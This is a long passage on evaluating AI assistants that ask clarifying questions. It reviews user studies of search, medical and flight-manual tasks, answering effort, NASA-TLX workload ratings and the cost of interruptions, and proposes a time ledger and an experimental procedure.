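Two experts wrote off-topic, mediocre and good clarifying questions. For someone looking for the scientific name of Idaho's state flower, the off-topic question was about the state flag. The mediocre and good questions were both "What do you want to know about the Idaho State flower?", but they came with different answer options. The good one included "Scientific name", while the mediocre one offered the year the state adopted the flower instead.

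| Question the person clicked | Correct pages bookmarked, per page of results | Quality of the ranking, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No question shown | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Off-topic | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Related but not useful | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Related and useful | 1.17 | 0.42 |

A good question raised the number of correct bookmarks by 0.36 standard deviations, and an off-topic one lowered it by 0.55, based on the standard deviation of scores without questions (1.21). Mediocre questions left the number about the same, so the article's description of them as harmful must be based on other measures.

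Over a whole task, bad questions seem to have added work without worsening the result. People who saw no questions found 2.40 correct pages per task with 3.2 searches. Those who clicked a question in a session with no good ones found 2.53 but ran 4.5 searches, apparently recovering from the bad questions by searching again. In sessions that included good questions, people who clicked a question found 3.17 correct pages with about five searches.

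The system chose at random which question to show, but people decided whether to click it. Those who clicked an off-topic question may have been less attentive or more confused by the task, which would make such questions look worse than they are. The good questions also had an advantage because the experts who wrote them knew what the person was looking for, which a real assistant wouldn't know.

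A later experiment avoided the problem of clicking by comparing people according to what they saw. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 paid online participants four search tasks, and one group saw no questions. People found an average of 2.96 correct pages in sessions where the interface showed only good questions, against 1.86 in the group without questions. Despite its size, the difference was not statistically significant, because results varied so much between sessions.

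Scoring each page of results instead of the finished task could reverse the apparent result. The group without questions bookmarked 1.02 correct pages per page of results, while people who saw a series of good questions bookmarked 0.65. The second group ran more searches, so the correct pages they found were probably spread over more pages of results. An evaluator should score the finished task, since that is what the user wants to get done.

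### Why the assistant's own score isn't enough

Testing the assistant alone would cost much less, but it requires assuming that people who use it will do about as well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

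When researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the transcripts, people often left out important details, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always include it in their final answer. Clarifying questions could help with the missing details, but they wouldn't help someone choose the right condition from a list of suggestions. An evaluation that stops at the assistant's reply would miss this second problem, so evaluations should measure the person's own decision. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may draw out more of the details, but a better score for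 the assistant alone wouldn't show that its users' decisions had improved too.

People with an assistant can also do better than the assistant alone. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Participants could read the manual, ask an assistant that retrieved passages from it, or do both. The researchers also put each question to the assistant once, exactly as written. People with the assistant scored significantly higher than the assistant alone at all three model sizes. The largest model clearly outperformed the middle one when the models worked alone, but had no significant advantage when people used them.

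The two studies probably reached opposite results because their participants worked under different conditions. Froma and colleagues' participants could paste the question straight into the chat, as most of them did at first, and could check the manual if the reply seemed wrong. Bean and colleagues' participants had to describe a medical situation in their own words and judge the reply without an authoritative document. The assistant's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what its users will achieve, depending on what they have to tell it and what they can check.

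Froma and colleagues had no group that worked with the manual alone, so their result doesn't show that the assistant helped anyone. Participants used the manual, alone or together with the assistant, for about a third of their answers, so some of the gain may have come from their own reading. Bean and colleagues could say that the models gave people no advantage because they had a control group. A study of clarifying questions can also include a group without an assistant, alongside one whose assistant asks questions and one whose assistant answers directly. If both kinds of assistant leave people no better off than working alone, improving the questions may not be the most urgent task.

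Of the flight-manual questions, participants did worst on the one asking how long a plane takes to turn around in the air at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full 360-degree turn, but turning around takes only 180 degrees. Many participants copied the wrong figure even when the reply mentioned 360 degrees. If the assistant had asked "Do you mean a half turn or a full circle?", they might have noticed the difference, but only an experiment with people could show whether they would.

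## Counting the effort of answering

Answering "a half turn" would take a few seconds and might save the person from copying a wrong figure and correcting it later. Because a clarifying question both adds work and moves it from one part of the exchange to another, an evaluator has to count all the time the person spends, not just the time spent answering.

### A time ledger

The person's time falls under five entries: writing the request, reading and answering questions, waiting, checking the result, and correcting it. Suppose a traveller needs a hotel in Portland that accepts dogs and costs less than $180. With an assistant that answers immediately, the traveller writes down the price and the dog but forgets the state, and the assistant assumes Oregon. The other assistant receives only "hotel in Portland next weekend", then asks about the state, the budget and any pets. With invented figures,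 the ledger might look like this:

| Seconds spent on | Direct answer, traveller meant Maine | Direct answer, traveller meant Oregon | Three questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing the request | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| reading and answering questions | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| waiting | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| checking the result | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| correcting it | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 140 | 85 | 95 |

Answering the questions takes 25 seconds, but making the request takes 20 seconds less, so the traveller spends only 5 seconds more explaining what they want. A traveller who meant Maine saves 45 seconds overall, mostly because they don't have to check a useless list and ask for another. One who meant Oregon loses 10 seconds. On average, the questions save time if more than about 18% of these travellers mean Maine.

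The first entry depends on what people expect. Someone using the assistant for the first time doesn't know that it will ask clarifying questions, so they will probably write the longer request. After a few weeks they may write less, or they may learn what the assistant always asks and include it from the start. A single session can't show either change.

Waiting time counts as effort only while the person is waiting. If they turn to other work, the disruption to that work counts instead and needs its own measurement. A fall in checking time is ambiguous, because people may be checking faster or may have stopped looking for mistakes.

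### What the logs record

Software can fill in most of the record of answering effort from timestamps. The time per answer runs from when a question appears to when the person replies. It includes reading, thinking, looking something up and typing, as well as any time away from the screen. One long break can distort a group's average. The median avoids this problem, but medians can't be added to get the total time. An evaluator can instead cap long pauses at a limit chosen in advance, use the resulting mean in the record, and report the median alongside it.

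Another measure is the number of words a person types. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, suggest it as one way to quantify the effort of telling a model what you want. If the evaluator counts the words in the request, the answers and the corrections together, the total shows whether questions merely replace a long request with several short replies. But it leaves out reading. In one of Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, the assistant asked what mattered more in a pair of earbuds and offered two options, each with an advantage and a drawback. Answering took one click and no typing, but the question and its options came to 34 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person would spend eight or nine seconds reading them before starting to weigh a secure fit against comfort.

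Many automated tests count turns, because a simulated user has no reading speed and never gets tired. But turns are a poor measure of effort. Li and colleagues give "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" as an example of a yes-or-no question, and one of their open questions asks which hobbies the person enjoys and why. Both count as one turn, although the first takes a word to answer and the second could take a paragraph. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask questions before generating an image, using yes-or-no, multiple-choice and free-response questions because they require different levels of effort from the user.

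Counting turns can also encourage an assistant to demand more effort in each turn. If a test allows three turns, the assistant can learn the most by asking the broadest questions it can or by packing several into one message, and neither raises the turn count. A better approach is to time a small group of people answering each type of question and weight the questions by those times. If a choice between two options takes 5 seconds and an open question takes 40, three turns with one question each could take the person from 15 seconds to two minutes.

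People also skip questions or say that they don't know. Glean's *clarifying questions*, a help page for a workplace assistant, describes an interface that shows one to three questions at a time, each with two to four clickable options, a field for other answers and a Skip button. If the person skips, the assistant uses reasonable defaults.

A skipped question can mean that the person doesn't know, doesn't care, finds the question irrelevant or is in a hurry. An evaluator can tell these apart by asking why, but only occasionally, since each follow-up adds another question. Separate buttons for "I don't know" and "No preference" would also help, because the assistant should respond to them differently. If someone doesn't know the voltage of their heating system, the assistant should look it up or explain how to find it, but if they don't care which colour the thermostat is, it can just pick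 one.

Without a Skip button, people may choose an option at random, and the log will then contain a complete set of answers with no sign that some are worthless.

### What people can and will answer

The 2020 product-search experiment by Zou and colleagues is still useful because it recorded what real people did when a system kept asking them questions. Each participant chose a familiar category of Amazon products and read the description of one product from it. The description then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking whether particular features or terms were relevant to it. Participants could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". After each answer, they saw the next question and pictures of the system's sixteen highest-ranked products. They could stop at any time.

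The experiment had two versions with different participants. In the first, the system ignored the 53 participants' answers and used the correct answers from the product description. This showed how people behave when the search goes as well as possible. In the second, the system used the 48 participants' answers, including the wrong ones.

| | System used correct answers | System used people's own answers |
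|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, mean | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Seconds per answer, mean | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not Sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |

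Zou and colleagues conclude that people are willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. The two figures are the averages of two groups. The second group answered more questions because its members' mistakes made the system take longer to find the product, not because they were more patient. Most people in the first group stopped when they had found what they were looking for, so their average mostly reflects how many questions the search needed. When asked directly, about half of them said they would answer 6 to 10.

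Multiplying the number of answers by the time per answer gives about 81 seconds per product in the first group and 131 in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, mistaken answers added about 50 seconds per product. They also seem to have made the experience worse, as 84% of the first group found the system helpful, compared with 66% of the second.

In the first group, correct answers took 6.6 seconds on average, wrong answers 7.1 and "Not Sure" answers 10.8. Weighting these times by how often each kind of answer occurred shows that almost a third of the total answering time went on wrong or uninformative replies. Reporting only the average time per answer would hide this.

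The mistakes were concentrated in a small set of questions that people nearly always got wrong, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous. Removing those questions would both reduce effort and improve the results. In their later web search experiment, Zou and colleagues also found that people needed less effort when they saw only the high-quality questions.

These numbers shouldn't set a limit for a present-day assistant. The participants were experienced online workers paid $2.50 for the study, and the researchers excluded anyone who seemed to answer at random, so the sample was probably more patient and accurate than the general public. The task was also unusual because participants had to remember a description somebody else had written. Shoppers know their own needs better, but often haven't decided on the details. The time per answer probably includes some time spent looking at the sixteen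 pictures, which would belong under checking in the ledger. The experiment's more lasting contribution is evidence against the assumption, common in automated tests, that people will answer every question and always get it right.

### The NASA Task Load Index

Logs can't show how hard the work felt. The usual instrument for this is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of five. The ratings and weights in this example are invented:

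| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | how much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took | 40 | 4 |
| Physical demand | how much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | how rushed the pace felt | 30 | 2 |
| Performance | how well they think they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 20 | 3 |
| Effort | how hard they had to work to do that well | 35 | 1 |
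| Frustration | how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 50 | 5 |

The weights come from a second step. The person looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, so the weights always add up to 15. The overall score is:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

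In the example, the weighted score is 38. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, known as the Raw TLX, which is 30 here. The weighted score is higher because this person considered frustration the main source of workload. The raw version is quicker, and its scores are easier to compare across people because each scale counts equally for everyone.

Researchers who study clarifying questions often use only the mental demand scale, with good reason. Answering a question may take ten seconds, while rating six scales and comparing 15 pairs would take much longer. Researchers can ask a single item after every task, which gives them several measurements per person. Physical demand hardly varies when people are typing or clicking, so including it makes the score less sensitive. If questions raise mental demand by 12 points and change nothing else, the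 Raw TLX rises by only 2, which a small study will probably miss.

The main objection to using the mental demand scale alone is that a bad question often isn't mentally demanding. Someone who has already written "Portland, Maine" can answer "Which Portland?" without thinking, but may be annoyed at having to. The frustration scale would probably pick up that annoyance, while the mental demand scale would record almost nothing. A single item is also noisier than an average of several, and its results can't be compared with published NASA-TLX totals.

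A reasonable compromise is to ask about mental demand and frustration after each task and to use all six NASA-TLX scales once at the end. Researchers should report each scale as well as the average, because lower mental demand and higher frustration can cancel out in the average. They should also label a single rating as a single rating, not as a NASA-TLX score.

The wording of survey items matters as much as their number. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how mentally demanding it was to evaluate the response. This leaves out the work of answering the clarifying questions, which they measured separately at the end. To compare the total effort two assistants require of users, the item should ask about everything from the first message to the finished result.

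### How demanding people find the questions

Li and colleagues compared answering questions with explaining preferences unprompted. Their 388 participants had up to five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a paragraph. Others chatted with GPT-4, then a leading model, which asked them yes-or-no questions, open questions, or whether made-up examples fit their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles. Each combination of subject and method had 19 to 31 people.

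Participants then rated mental demand from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues plot the averages without listing them, and conclude that people generally found the interactive methods as demanding as writing the paragraph, or less so. The advantage was clearest for yes-or-no questions and for judging examples. In the abstract, they make the slightly stronger claim that interactive elicitation takes less effort than either writing or labelling.

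After the five minutes, each person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had told it. Li and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues repeated this for each minute of the conversation and measured the area under the resulting curve, so methods that produced useful information early scored higher. By this measure, yes-or-no questions, the easier format, did better than written paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to be sure about the moral one.

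This is a helpful way to combine information with time, but it leaves out the time participants spent waiting for GPT-4 to write its questions. Li and colleagues subtracted those delays because they wanted to compare methods, not the speed of a particular model. An evaluation of a finished product should include them.

The groups' effort ratings covered different activities, since the writers rated the demand of "writing your answer" and the others rated "interacting with the chatbot". The chatbot kept asking questions for five minutes, whereas writers could submit their paragraph early. All participants rated the effort before they saw the new cases, when they didn't yet know how well they had explained themselves. People who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral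 questions, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". With a real assistant, writers would have had to spend some of the effort they saved on making corrections.

Li and colleagues also compared answering questions with writing a careful paragraph, which few people do when looking for a hotel. Someone who would otherwise type six words and get an answer does more work when the assistant asks questions, even easy ones. The result therefore supports asking when the alternative is a long, detailed prompt, but it doesn't show that questions reduce effort compared with getting a direct answer.

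*Ask Before or After?*, by Jung, Ho, Quartson and Cheshire, examines the timing of clarification in generative AI and appears in the *Proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Creativity and Cognition*. Zheng and colleagues summarize it as finding that clarifying questions can increase people's trust and confidence in the system but can also demand more cognitive effort. Their summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so we can't tell from it whether the gain in confidence was worth the effort. An evaluator should measure both, because a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed the added effort.

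Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study found the questions fairly easy to answer, rating the effort at 2.8 out of 7. But they got only two questions per scenario, and the researchers had picked each question as the best of three candidates. An assistant that writes its questions on the spot may well get a worse rating.

### When measured time and felt effort disagree

In the same experiment, people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. But both groups found evaluating the response about equally demanding, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.6 out of 7, which is not a significant difference. One likely explanation is that such ratings reflect how hard the work feels at a given moment more than how long it lasts. For example, reading a hotel list for a minute isn't necessarily more demanding than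 reading it for 40 seconds.

The 26 seconds saved on reviewing leave out the time spent on the questions. Reading two questions of roughly 30 words each and choosing between the options probably takes 20 to 30 seconds. People may therefore have spent about as long in total, but less of it reviewing the answer.

Ratings can also depend on whether people judge one question or the whole series. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the participants in the first version said the questions were easy to answer, but 14% had stopped because they were tired of answering. A long series of easy questions can still be tiring. An evaluator who asks only about individual questions would miss this, so at least one rating should cover the whole exchange.

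Waiting time and people's ratings can point in opposite directions. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment in which people rated answers that arrived within two seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than slower ones. Many took the pause as a sign that the system was thinking. A delay before a clarifying question could have a similar effect, but it still takes up the person's time, and the evaluator should count that time even if nobody complains.

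Which measure to rely on depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many insurance claims its staff can process in a day should use measured time, because it pays for their working hours. Someone trying to predict whether people will skip questions or stop using the assistant should give more weight to felt effort, and check the prediction against what people do. Someone choosing between two question formats that take equally long can use the ratings of felt effort.

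Time is a poor measure of burden when people value what they are doing. A minute spent on one of Tix's thought-provoking questions may be less of a burden than a minute spent retyping an address. Ratings can understate burden, because people who are used to filling in forms may rate a tedious exchange as normal, and an average can hide a minority for whom answering is difficult. Li and colleagues note that less typing could make language models more accessible to people with limited time or physical ability. An evaluator can test this by reporting time and ratings separately for people who use a phone, a screen reader or a second language, some of whom may need a minute for a question that takes most people five seconds.

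## Measuring the cost of interrupting busy people

A traveller waiting in a chat for a list of hotels can answer "Which Portland?" in about five seconds and loses almost no other time. If the question arrives while the traveller is filling in a budget spreadsheet, answering still takes five seconds, but the traveller also has to leave the spreadsheet, find the right row again and perhaps redo a sum. The time spent with the assistant is the same in both cases, so measuring only that would miss the extra time lost on the spreadsheet.

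An evaluator should record what the person was doing when each question appeared. Software can do this roughly by checking whether the assistant's window was in front and whether the person had typed or clicked in another program during the previous half-minute. The evaluator should keep results for waiting people and busy people separate. An assistant that replies within seconds mostly reaches people who are still waiting, while an agent that works for an hour mostly reaches people who have started something else, so an average over both groups would depend on how long the test tasks were.

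### What happens during an interruption

An interruption makes someone suspend a task before finishing it, with the intention of coming back. It has four phases, each with its own measure:

| Phase | What the traveller does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | notices that the assistant has a question | response delay, from the alert until the person opens the question |
| Switch | finishes typing a figure and leaves the spreadsheet | whether the person stopped at a natural break or in the middle of a step |
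| Answer | reads the question and chooses Maine | answering time |
| Return | finds the right row and types the next figure | resumption lag, from sending the answer until the next action on the spreadsheet, and errors soon afterwards |

Annoyance and stress can arise in any phase, so they need ratings that cover the whole episode.

A long response delay mainly holds up the assistant. It may not harm the person, who may be waiting for a convenient moment to stop. Resumption lag comes closer to measuring the time the person loses, but it depends on what counts as returning to the task. Someone can bring a spreadsheet to the front of the screen within a second and then stare at it for ten seconds before continuing to work.

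The length of the lag depends partly on what happens before the switch. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, proposed that people resume more easily if they can prepare between the alert and the interruption. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, found that a brief chance to prepare reduced the time people lost on returning to a puzzle. Changing the visual cues before they returned made it harder to resume. An agent that rearranges a document while its owner is answering a question could cause the same difficulty.

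The content of the question also affects how disruptive it is. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which longer and more demanding interruptions made people take longer to resume their task. A question that requires the traveller to look up a booking may therefore delay them by more than the time spent looking it up.

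### Good and bad moments to interrupt

*If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. First, 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and noted where each step ended. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that an interruption would do the least harm at a boundary most viewers had noticed, and the most harm in the middle of a step on which viewers disagreed.

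Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarized short news videos and searched for academic publications. They did each type of task four times, once with an interruption at a predicted good moment, once at a predicted bad moment, once at a random moment and once without interruption. The interruption was a full-screen window with a paragraph of news, for which they had to pick a headline. After each task they filled in a modified NASA-TLX, which replaced physical demand with a rating of annoyance and added a question about how respectful the program had been of their task.

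The students reported 56% more annoyance, 49% more frustration and 55% more time pressure when they were interrupted at bad moments than at good ones. They also rated the program as 43% more respectful when it interrupted at good moments. The paper's introduction calls the annoyance figure a 56% reduction from bad to good moments, but reversing a 56% rise gives a reduction of only 36%.

After correction for multiple comparisons, good and bad moments differed significantly on all four of these ratings, but good and random moments differed significantly only on time pressure. The comparison with random moments is more relevant here, because an assistant that asks as soon as it gets stuck interrupts people at more or less random moments. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

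Adamczyk and Bailey found no effect of timing on resumption lag or on the time people spent on the main task. Their software recorded events only to the nearest second and counted people as having returned when the main window came to the front, so it could not detect a short delay or the time someone spent finding their place. The video task exaggerated the harm of bad timing, because the pop-up covered the film and made its narration hard to follow.

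The news paragraphs were unrelated to anything the students wanted. A clarifying question helps with the person's own request, so it may be more welcome, but it may also be more irritating if the person thought they had handed the work over.

### Faster work, more stress

Time alone can be a misleading measure of an interruption's effect. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager who had just returned from holiday. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent instant messages about every two minutes. In one set the supervisor asked about staff, the subject of the emails, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

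| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort, out of 20 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People spent about 10% less time on the emails when the supervisor interrupted them, partly because they wrote less, and they made no more errors. The times exclude the interruptions themselves, so people didn't necessarily finish earlier. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this led to more stress, frustration and effort.

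An evaluator who looked only at time and errors might conclude that the interruptions had helped. The totals also can't show whether people were slow just after each interruption and caught up later. Mark and colleagues raise this possibility and say that testing it would require measuring working speed right after an interruption. An experiment with about 20 minutes of interrupted work is also too short to show whether the stress would fade or build up over weeks.

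Questions on the same topic as the emails were no less stressful than unrelated ones, and people spent about the same time on the emails either way. So it is risky to assume that a clarifying question does little harm just because it concerns the project the person is working on. But the supervisor's questions didn't help anyone answer an email, and a question that moves the person's current work forward might have a different effect.

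This experiment doesn't support the popular claim that people need about 23 minutes to get back to a task after an interruption. The 22.77 minutes in the table is how long people took to answer a dozen emails without any interruptions.

### Who chooses the moment

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested four ways for an interface to ask a question, all on the same 36 people: immediate, where the interface insists on an answer at once; negotiated, where the person decides when to answer; mediated, where the interface holds the question until the person seems less busy; and scheduled, where it asks at fixed times.

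The main task was a video game in which characters jumped from a building and the player moved stretcher-bearers to catch them. Saving a character took three successful bounces. The interrupting task was to choose which of two coloured shapes matched a third, sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape. The matching task covered the game, which kept running underneath. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers and 80 matching tasks.

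| Method | In the experiment | A similar design for an assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | the match covered the game at once | a window that blocks other work until the user answers | promptest matches, but the most matching errors |
| Negotiated | the screen flashed and the player chose when to switch | a small badge that the user opens when ready | most jumpers saved, but many matches late or not done |
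| Mediated | the software waited until few jumpers were on the screen | a question held back until the user seems less busy | middling on most measures |
| Scheduled | matches appeared every 25 seconds | one batch of questions every hour | fewest switches between tasks, but fewest jumpers saved |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall unless small delays in handling the interruption are critical, in which case the immediate method is best. People did not use the extra time under negotiation to match more carefully, and the first report of the experiment, *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), describes the delay as procrastination. When an assistant asks a question, such a delay could leave it idle or working on a wrong guess, so the best method also depends on how much the assistant gains from an early answer.

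The tests did not show that the mediated method saved more jumpers than the immediate one. The mediated method estimated how busy a player was from the number of jumpers on the screen, which is a crude measure. A better rule might have worked, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a system designed to find quiet moments does so.

Before the experiment, participants described their experience and how well they coped with interruptions. None of these answers strongly predicted their performance. Their rankings of the four methods afterwards were more informative, because people tended to do better on several measures with the methods they preferred. Having participants try several designs and rank them is therefore more useful than asking them in advance whether interruptions bother them.

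The experiment was much more hectic than office work. A new match arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, and players could miss jumpers whenever they left the game, whereas a spreadsheet doesn't change while its owner is away. McFarlane counted saved jumpers, errors and delays, but did not time how long players took to get back into the game. The matches also did not affect the game, so the results can't show what happens when an answer improves something the person cares about.

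### Programmers and proactive assistants

Two recent studies of programmers come closer to current AI assistants, though both are mainly about unrequested suggestions, not clarifying questions. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each. One version acted only on request. Another also offered help or edited the code unprompted, for example when the student ran the program, finished a block of code or did nothing for 30 seconds. The third did the same, but also used a cursor to show where the assistant was working and let students attach a discussion to a particular line.

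| | On request only | Unprompted | Unprompted, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to interpret each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Feeling of disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |

Pu and colleagues describe the unprompted versions as more efficient. Students spent less time interpreting each response with these versions, but the time they took per program, about 17 minutes on average, did not differ significantly between versions. An assistant that sends more and simpler messages could reduce the time per message without saving any time overall. The statistical test treated 857 exchanges from 18 people as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the difference in interpretation time. Making the assistant's activity visible may have reduced disruption, but the fall in disruption ratings from 4.61 to 3.78 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

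Students engaged with 53% of the assistant's 398 unprompted actions and ignored or missed 35%. Pu and colleagues classed the remaining 12% as disruptions, meaning the student turned to the action, found it unhelpful and interruptive, and dismissed or undid it. This definition excludes useful suggestions that made students lose their train of thought. A clarifying question can be both useful and disruptive, so an evaluator should record usefulness and disruption separately.

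Counts of disruptions can mislead unless the evaluator divides them by the number of opportunities to disrupt. Pu and colleagues report 18 disruptions while students were implementing their plans, about a third of the total and more than at any other stage. But 38% of all exchanges took place at that stage, so its disruption rate, about 5% per exchange, was close to the overall average. The rate during debugging was only about 1.5%. These figures suggest that debugging was a good time to offer help, but not that implementation was an unusually bad one.

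Inactivity was a poor sign that a student was free. Participants said that when they stopped typing for a long time, they were usually thinking through the design or trying to solve a problem. Software that waits for a pause in typing may therefore interrupt people when they are concentrating hardest.

Laboratory tasks end within the hour, and participants don't have to keep working with the program afterwards. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers doing their own work for five days. An assistant in their code editor offered suggestions about code quality 229 times, at three kinds of moment. Developers could open a suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

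| When the suggestion appeared | Number | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% |
| After an ambiguous request to the assistant | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer declined an edit by the assistant | 39 | 31% |

Developers dismissed 62% of the suggestions that followed a declined edit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that assistants should offer help at natural boundaries in the work, which fits the earlier research. But the assistant also offered different things at the three moments. After a commit it offered to review the changes, while after a declined edit it offered more help to developers who had just rejected its work. Some of those developers may have dismissed the suggestion because they didn't want more help from the assistant, rather than because it came at a bad time.

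Only the ambiguous requests resemble situations where an assistant would ask a clarifying question. Even there, the assistant offered guidance and suggestions instead of asking what the developer meant, so the 46% is not the share of people who would answer a question. Those developers had also just asked for an edit, and many were probably still waiting for it rather than absorbed in other work.

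The 46% is 16 of 35 events. Even if the events were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 62%, which includes the rates for both other moments.

The number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, and the logs include some people who didn't complete the study. Kuo and colleagues report that the rates stayed stable over the five days and take this as a sign that the suggestions remained useful. But if the people who found the suggestions annoying stopped first, the rate among those who remained could stay level or rise while the assistant was driving users away. An evaluator should separately report the rate for people who stayed to the end, and ask the others why they left.

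Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy code from a suggestion the assistant had initiated, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. Good timing may explain some of the difference, but Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the type of suggestion probably contributed too. When developers had asked for help, 42% of the suggestions were example snippets that they had to adapt, compared with 15% when the assistant had taken the initiative. Most of the other suggestions were patches that developers could apply directly.

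Kuo and colleagues also used a test for paired measurements on 33 cases drawn randomly from each group, but random draws don't create meaningful pairs. Even a valid test would have compared how long people took to deal with a suggestion, not how long they took to get back to their code.

### A procedure for studying a clarifying assistant

An evaluator can directly measure how much interruptions disrupt people by giving participants another task while the assistant works. This proposed procedure combines methods from these experiments.

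Suppose participants ask an assistant to plan a trip, then enter invoices into a spreadsheet while it works. Entering invoices is a suitable second task because people act often, software can time each action, and every entry is either right or wrong. The evaluator should pay for good results on both tasks, or some people will neglect the invoices and watch the assistant. Everyone should practise first so ordinary learning doesn't hide the effect of the questions.

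The assistant asks questions in some sessions and none in others, and participants should know which kind of session they are in. People who expect a question may hurry, as Mark and colleagues' participants apparently did, or keep checking the assistant's window, so the time between questions is not a clean baseline. Comparing that time with sessions without questions estimates the effect of expecting one. In both kinds of session, the assistant should deliver the finished plan only after participants have finished the invoices, so that it doesn't interrupt them.

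When the assistant has a question ready, the software can randomly either show it at once or hold it until the participant finishes the current invoice. Bailey and Konstan (2006) made a similar comparison between interruptions during and between tasks such as adding and counting. The log for one question might look like this:

| Event | Seconds since the question appeared |
|---|---|
| Participant opens the question | 12 |
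| Participant sends the answer | 20 |
| Spreadsheet comes to the front | 22 |
| Participant types the next figure | 29 |

The response delay was 12 seconds, the answering time 8 and the resumption lag 9. If the participant normally pauses for 3 seconds before typing a figure, the interruption added 6 seconds to that pause. Ending the measurement when the spreadsheet came to the front would have given a lag of 2 seconds instead of 9.

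Resumption lag doesn't include any slower work that follows, so the evaluator should also compare whole sessions with the same number of invoices:

interruption cost = (session time with questions − time spent on the questions) − session time without questions

Suppose a participant takes 20 minutes to process 40 invoices without questions and 21 minutes with three questions, including half a minute spent on the questions. The interruptions then add another half minute to the work, or 10 seconds per question. The formula subtracts the time spent on the questions because that time already counts as part of the exchange with the assistant. Plotting participants' speed in the minutes after each answer would show whether they start slowly and then catch up.

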